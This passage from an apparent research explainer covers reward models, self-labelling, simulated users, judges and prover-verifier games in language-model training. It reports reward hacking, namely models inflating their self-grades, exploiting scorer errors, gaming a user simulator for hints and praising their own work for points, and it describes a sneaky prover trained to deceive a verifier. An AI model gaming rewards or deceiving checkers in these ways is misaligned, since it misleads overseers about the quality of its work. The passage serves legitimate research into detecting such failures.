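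Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer preferred over an attack, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps, but the total computation tripled. Nobody labelled the added pairs by hand. The method treats an answer as bad if the second reward model scores it unusually low, so errors that both reward models share remain.

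Here the reward model is trained against another learner, the attacking policy. The policy gains from the reward model's mistakes, but retraining removes them, so the two have no shared objective that would preserve an error.

For some tasks, rules can identify correct answers with high precision. *Cooper* (2025) uses such rules to anchor the reward model while updating it together with the policy on reasoning problems. This reduced reward hacking.

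### When the model supplies the labels

Outside labels cost money, so developers sometimes let a model label its own answers. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this should help as long as the majority answer is better than the model's typical answer.

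Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, connect this kind of training to a pure coordination game, like the lever game, in which the players are the policy's own samples. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample gives the same one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. The rewards are then 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the 40% answer grows fastest and eventually replaces the others. Once all samples agree, a different answer earns nothing. Any answer can therefore be an equilibrium, and training almost always settles on the one that was most common at the start.

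*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model gave 0 as its final answer to a problem about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answers. Because every sample ended with 0, they all matched the majority vote and received the maximum reward of 1.0.

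Answering 0 is an arbitrary convention private to this run, and another run might settle on 1. If each policy's answers were then judged by the other's majority vote, both would score nothing, like two lever players from separate runs who had learned to pick different levers. The lever game differs in that matching levers earns a real point, whereas agreeing on 0 doesn't help someone preparing a sugar solution.

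*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training sharply reduced performance in three Qwen models, but this doesn't always happen. Strengthening the most common answer is useful if that answer is usually right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without outside labels works as unsettled.

Encouraging varied answers can prevent the collapse but can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang analyse a term that pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, the policy always settles on one if the term's weight is below 0.10, and always spreads evenly over all ten if it is above 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the starting point. The term treats all answers alike, so it never moves a less common correct answer ahead of a more common wrong one. In a test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare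 answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

Other forms of self-labelling also tend to strengthen what the model already does. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward is the log-probability the model gives to its own answer. If each round reached the exact optimum of the standard objective, with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference, the next policy would be

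$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them so they sum to 1. If the model chooses between two answers and gives one a 60% probability, that probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not the answer is correct.

A model can also grade its own answers directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let these grades set the reward for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks, so each model could earn more reward by giving itself higher grades. The grades rose substantially without a matching rise in accuracy, particularly for summaries, where quality is harder to define. When the grades did not affect the reward, they were less inflated, but some overconfidence remained.

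### Two policies and a passive judge

Nash learning from human feedback treats preference training as a game in which the scorer is not a player. It drops the assumption that people judge answers on one scale. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

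*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore uses a preference model $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and no rival can beat it more than half the time. A policy that always answered A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

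The preference model sets the payoffs but receives none and makes no choices. The two policies are the players, and one's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Equilibrium policies from separate runs are therefore interchangeable, so private conventions aren't a problem. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that there is only one equilibrium with a KL penalty.

The preference model's mistakes still matter. If it wrongly prefers S to every other answer, then without a KL penalty both policies give S at equilibrium. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has the same weakness. Its two policies move in turn, and the follower receives the leader's answer before trying to improve on it, but they still compete under a preference model that may be wrong.

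### Pairing policies and reward models across rounds

Training in rounds produces a series of policies and reward models, and developers could score every policy with every reward model. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for image generators, which were trained alongside discriminators that learn to tell generated images from real ones. They saved 20 versions of each from one training run and tested all 400 pairs. A generator's average success at fooling the discriminators tracked an independent measure of image quality. Some of the most informative pairs matched early generators with later discriminators, and the average stopped being useful when they left out pairs of versions from distant points in training.

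Suppose preference training runs for three rounds, and each reward model overrates a different answer worth 3. Each round's labels correct the error that the previous policy exploited, and the developers keep all the labels.

| Policy (its answer) | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (B1) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Round 2 (B2) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
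| Round 3 (B3) | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Three separate runs could produce the same numbers, but the order of the rounds here makes them more informative. Each cell to the right of the diagonal is a score from a reward model trained on labels for that policy's answers, so a drop there is good evidence that the earlier score was wrong. The top right cell also shows whether the correction lasted. If the developers had discarded the first round's labels, reward model 3 might have gone back to scoring B1 at 8, and comparing only neighbouring rounds would miss this.

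If a policy's scores stay high in every later round, either its answers are good or it has exploited an error that the labellers repeat. The scores are even less informative when the model supplies its own labels. Once a run trained on majority votes has settled on the answer 0, that answer will get full marks under the votes from any later round. Scoring it with votes from a separate run could reveal the problem, because that run may have settled on a different answer.

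### Why outside labels don't create a teammate

Like a partner in self-play, a reward model refitted to outside labels has an objective, responds to the policy, and can form an equilibrium with it. But it responds differently from a teammate. If one lever player moves from lever 2 to lever 7, the other's best response is to move too. If a policy switches from B1 to A, an accurate reward model still scores B1 at 3 and A at 6. Retraining changes only the scores that were wrong, so the better it works, the less the scores depend on which policy supplied the answers.

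## What if training contains both a scorer and a partner who acts?

In a reference game, one agent seems to be both scorer and partner. A speaker sees two pictures, one marked as the target, and describes the target in words. A listener sees the same pictures without the mark, reads the description and picks a picture. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, gave both agents a reward of 1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one.

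The listener is a partner, although from the speaker's side it resembles a reward model because a finished text goes in and a number comes back. The listener only makes a pick, and the game computes the reward by comparing that pick with the true target. A new listener may pick differently, but the rule that turns picks into rewards stays the same. The listener also shares the reward, and if the speaker is meant to talk with people, a person will eventually take the listener's place. If the listener picked nothing and only rated the description, for example on clarity, it would be a scorer.

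### Language drift

Around 2020, when language models were much smaller, researchers used games like this to study what happens to English when agents train on a shared reward. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used a game in which a sender translated French into English and a receiver translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The sender's reward was the log-probability that the receiver gave to the correct German sentence, so it didn't directly measure whether the sender's text was good English.

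Joint training raised the German BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 16.3 to 24.5. The English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4 as the agents drifted towards a code of their own. Training only the receiver, which left the sender's English unchanged, still raised the German score to 22.4, so most of the gain didn't depend on the code.

Lee and colleagues then added two scorers to the sender's reward. One was a language model that scored how probable the message was as English. It would give a high score to a fluent sentence about democracy even if the scene showed two elephants and a lion, so the other scorer checked how well the message matched a picture of the scene. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered to 21.6, and adding the picture scorer raised it to 23.7. The German score also rose, to 26.9 and then 27.9, so the pair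 did not need to give up English to succeed.

Lazaridou and colleagues also replaced the listener with people. The table shows how often each partner picked the right picture from a difficult pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| How the speaker learned | Listener from training | People |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then game reward | 82% | 62% |
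| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, with game reward used only to choose among 20 samples | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. The KL penalty reduced the damage, but people still understood the speaker trained with it less well than one that had never played the game. The last speaker avoided the problem because the game reward could only change which caption it chose, not how it wrote.

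In another experiment, the agents developed a private convention even though the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target. When only the part of the speaker that chose captions was learning, the listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When both agents' image-processing networks also learned, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the listener picked correctly because the agents had come to use the sentence for something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat. A scorer that checked the caption for grammar and truth would have found nothing wrong with it.

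Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. A frozen listener can't learn new meanings, but a speaker can still adapt to its quirks. One type of speaker reached 93% with the frozen listener and 86% with people. The same type reached only 81% with people after training with a listener that was also learning.

### A simulated user and a judge

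Chatbot training now has a similar structure when it covers whole conversations. Real users are too slow and expensive for this, so a second language model plays a user with a goal, such as getting help with a blog post, and replies to the assistant. A scorer then grades the conversation.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up to train an assistant that asks useful questions instead of answering too soon. To judge a reply, the method simulates the next few turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then scores the resulting conversation. The score combines task success with a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and subtracts a penalty for length. A clarifying question can therefore receive a high reward even though it accomplishes nothing by itself.

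The average score depends on the policy $\pi$, the user $u$ and the scorer $r$:

$$J(\pi,u,r)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid \pi,u,z)}\big[r(z,\tau)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's goal and $\tau$ is the whole conversation. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this training objective, with the simulated user frozen. The user affects which conversations take place, while the scorer only changes the number each one receives. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the user as the transition function, which determines what the assistant sees next.

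So the simulated user is a partner, even if it never learns and has no reward of its own. It also stands in for the people who will use the assistant, and may imitate them poorly.

### Replacing one component at a time

Because $u$ and $r$ enter separately, a developer can replace either and keep the other:

$$\text{user gap}=J(\pi,u,r)-J(\pi,u',r),\qquad \text{scorer gap}=J(\pi,u,r)-J(\pi,u,r')$$

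The user gap is a cross-play test that can reveal a private convention, while the scorer gap is a cross-scoring test that can reveal an exploited score. Saved conversations are enough to measure the scorer gap, but measuring the user gap requires new ones, because a user's replies depend on what the assistant has written.

Suppose an assistant books train tickets, earning 6 points for a correct booking and 2 for a wrong one (all numbers here are illustrative). When they ask for "the usual", user 1 means a single ticket and user 2 means a return. Scorer 1 wrongly adds 2 points if the assistant praises its own work, while scorer 2 is accurate. An assistant trained with user 1 and scorer 1 learns to praise its own work and to book a single without asking which ticket the user means.

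| Conversation with | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The user gap is 4, and the true value also falls by 4 because user 2 gets the wrong ticket. The scorer gap is 2, but the true value stays at 6 because the conversation and the ticket don't change. An assistant that asked which ticket the user wanted and didn't praise itself might have a true value of 5.5 with either user, if asking the question lowered the value by half a point. Training with user 1 and scorer 1 would favour the assistant that scores 8, though its true value averages only 4 across the two users.

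The gaps can't always be separated this neatly. In a variant of the example, both users want a single ticket, but user 1 writes an enthusiastic thank-you whenever the assistant praises itself. Scorer 1 adds its 2 points for the thank-you instead of the self-praise.

| Conversation with | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| User 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Replacing the user lowers the score again, this time by 2, but nobody gets a worse ticket. A developer who replaced only the user might mistake an exploited score for a convention. Filling in all four cells helps distinguish the two. In the first table, the two gaps add up to the whole fall from 8 to 2. In this one, replacing either the user or the scorer removes the same 2 points, so those points depended on both together.

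### What a new user reveals

An agent may do worse with a new user simply because that user is harder to help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a simulated customer harder to understand by deleting each sentence of its replies with a probability of 40%. On a set of retail tasks, the success rate of an agent trained with the clear customer fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. The success rate of the same model without this training fell further, from 46.7% to 32.0%. The trained agent's drop is therefore not evidence that it had come to depend on its training partner. Detecting such dependence requires comparing how at least two policies perform with the same user.

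Suh and colleagues made this comparison with assistants built from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each assistant trained with a different simulated user, but the same two language-model judges supplied the reward. The simplest simulated user was an ordinary chatbot instructed to act like a user. Another was the same chatbot fine-tuned on messages that people had written to AI assistants. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100.

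| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When the fine-tuned user replaced the role-playing one, the assistant trained with the role-playing user lost 15.6 points. The untrained assistant lost 7.6 points, so about half of the trained assistant's loss can be attributed to a harder user.

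The rest doesn't look like a convention either. If each assistant had settled on private habits with its own user, each should do best with that user, just as lever players from separate runs do best with their own partners. But the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user matched the other assistant even when both were paired with the role-playing user. More likely, the role-playing user was too predictable and cooperative, so its assistant never practised with vague or awkward replies. Unfamiliar situations caused many of the failures in Overcooked too.

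In an exploratory experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter model playing the customer and another with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. A convention would produce this pattern, but it was gone after eight passes, the differences were within the noise, and each agent was trained only once. Real conventions may be rare in this kind of training because the simulated user is usually frozen and already speaks ordinary English. The assistant can adapt to the user's quirks, but the two can't agree on new meanings the way the speaker and listener did with Mike's hat.

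A simulated user's quirks can still do harm. *LOGIGEN* (2026) rewards an agent only if a database ends up in exactly the right state, which leaves little room to fool the scorer. Yet it describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrases that draw extra hints or favourable replies from one particular simulator. When the simulated user's wording varied little, the agent earned higher rewards in training but its results on a separate benchmark got worse. Its benchmark results held up when the user was more varied. Swapping the scorer would not have revealed this problem, because the database really was correct in the training conversations.

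Policies don't always depend heavily on the user they trained with. *UserRL* (2025) reports that its trained models transferred well to other simulated users and, in some evaluations, to real ones. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 and another with their own simulator, which had learned from human conversations, then tested both with nine new users. The agent trained with the human-based simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 across eight environments. Its lead ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points. These averages estimate how well the agents do with new users, but calculating the user gap would also require each agent's score with the simulator it trained with.

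### Testing with people

Simulated users can share habits, just as reward models can share errors. On a customer-service benchmark, Phan and colleagues measured how often one GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with different users. It succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading models played the user, but only 63.6% of the time with real people. Replacing one simulator with another would have changed the result by at most 2 points, so it would not have revealed the gap of about 20 points between simulated and real users.

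*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user in a similar benchmark with 451 people and rated 31 simulators on how closely they resembled human users. The best scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7.

Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants with 283 people. Each person worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, and at each turn chose the better of two assistants' replies, shown side by side.

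| Comparison | Share of choices won by the assistant named first |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user vs untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-playing user | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the judges' scores by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. In this test, people replaced both the simulated user and the scorer, writing the messages and choosing the winner, so the test alone can't show which of the two caused the problem. The last row is easier to interpret because its two assistants had trained with the same judges, so the difference between them must come from the simulated user.

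The judges may also have contributed to the lost gain. Even when the fine-tuned user took part in the test, the judges scored the assistant trained with the role-playing user 12 points above the untrained one, while people saw no such advantage. Some of those points may reflect qualities that judges reward and people don't value. But the fine-tuned user may also still differ from real people, and the study with people covered only writing. Having people grade saved conversations with the fine-tuned user would help separate these explanations, because only the scorer would change.

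The tests of CollabLLM similarly leave unclear how much of the simulated gain depended on the judge or on GPT-4o-mini, which again played the user. In simulation, the trained assistants performed 18.5% better at their tasks than the best baselines and were 46.3% more interactive. Most importantly, the training also helped real users. In a study with 201 people, the assistants raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

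*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested whether more varied simulated users produce better agents. One agent was fine-tuned on successful conversations with a standard simulated customer, and another on a mixture that included customers who were impatient, forgetful or reluctant to share information. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and the other 29.5%. With roughly 120 chats per agent, chance could produce a difference of that size. The difference in unwanted actions was clearer, with 10.2% of chats containing them for the agent trained on the mixture and 18.6% for the other.

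### When the user is also the scorer

Some methods take the reward from the simulated user itself. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained this way did better on a benchmark of real user requests than assistants trained with a separate judge, and training took much less computation.

One model then supplies both $u$ and $r$, so replacing it changes both. If the score falls, the new model may have steered the conversation differently, or it may have graded the same behaviour more harshly. The two roles can be tested separately. A different model can grade the saved conversations, which changes only $r$, or it can play the user while the original model grades the new conversations, which changes only $u$.

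### A checker with its own payoff

In a prover-verifier game, the scorer has its own objective. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used such a game to make a model's solutions easier to check. Larger models, the provers, write solutions, and a small model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Training alternates between the two sides.

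| Player | Does well when |
|---|---|
| Verifier | its verdict matches the known answer |
| Helpful prover | its solution is correct and the verifier accepts it |
| Sneaky prover | its solution is wrong and the verifier accepts it |

The verifier scores a finished text, as a reward model does in ordinary preference training. But its score is also a move in a game, because it determines both the verifier's reward and the prover's. Training therefore pushes the verifier to correct its mistakes, much as refitting a reward model to outside labels does.

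Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover and the verifier could develop a private convention. Suppose the helpful prover ends a solution with a star when it is confident of the answer, and the verifier learns to accept starred solutions. Both do well, although the verifier has learned nothing about checking a solution. The sneaky prover disrupts this by putting stars on wrong solutions. If it writes half of the starred solutions, a verifier that relies on the star is right about only half of them and has to check the reasoning instead.

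Both kinds of replacement test apply to this game. A developer can check whether the helpful prover relies on private signals by giving its solutions to a different verifier. Kirchner and colleagues gave them to people with limited time. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the prover's training went on, so the solutions had become easier to check in general, not just for one small model. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so training had also made that prover better at deceiving. A developer can look for weaknesses in the verifier by keeping it fixed and training a new sneaky prover against it.

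If the answers are known, the developer can detect exploited verdicts by counting the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, without needing a replacement verifier. This check isn't possible for problems without known answers, and a second verifier may share the original's mistakes.

A solution that is easy to check isn't necessarily more likely to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) repeated the training with some changes and found that the helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall, as it had in the original work. The paper's proposed remedy uses a separate model to solve the problem, and the helpful prover's accuracy did not decline this way.

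The verifier doesn't have to learn. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) contrasts the original prover-verifier games, in which both sides learn, with later work that trains a prover against a fixed verifier with formal guarantees of soundness. This fixed verifier is a scorer rather than a player, and because it never accepts a wrong solution, the prover can't earn reward by submitting one. Replacing it with another sound verifier could still be informative, because the new one might reject a correct solution written in a format it can't read.
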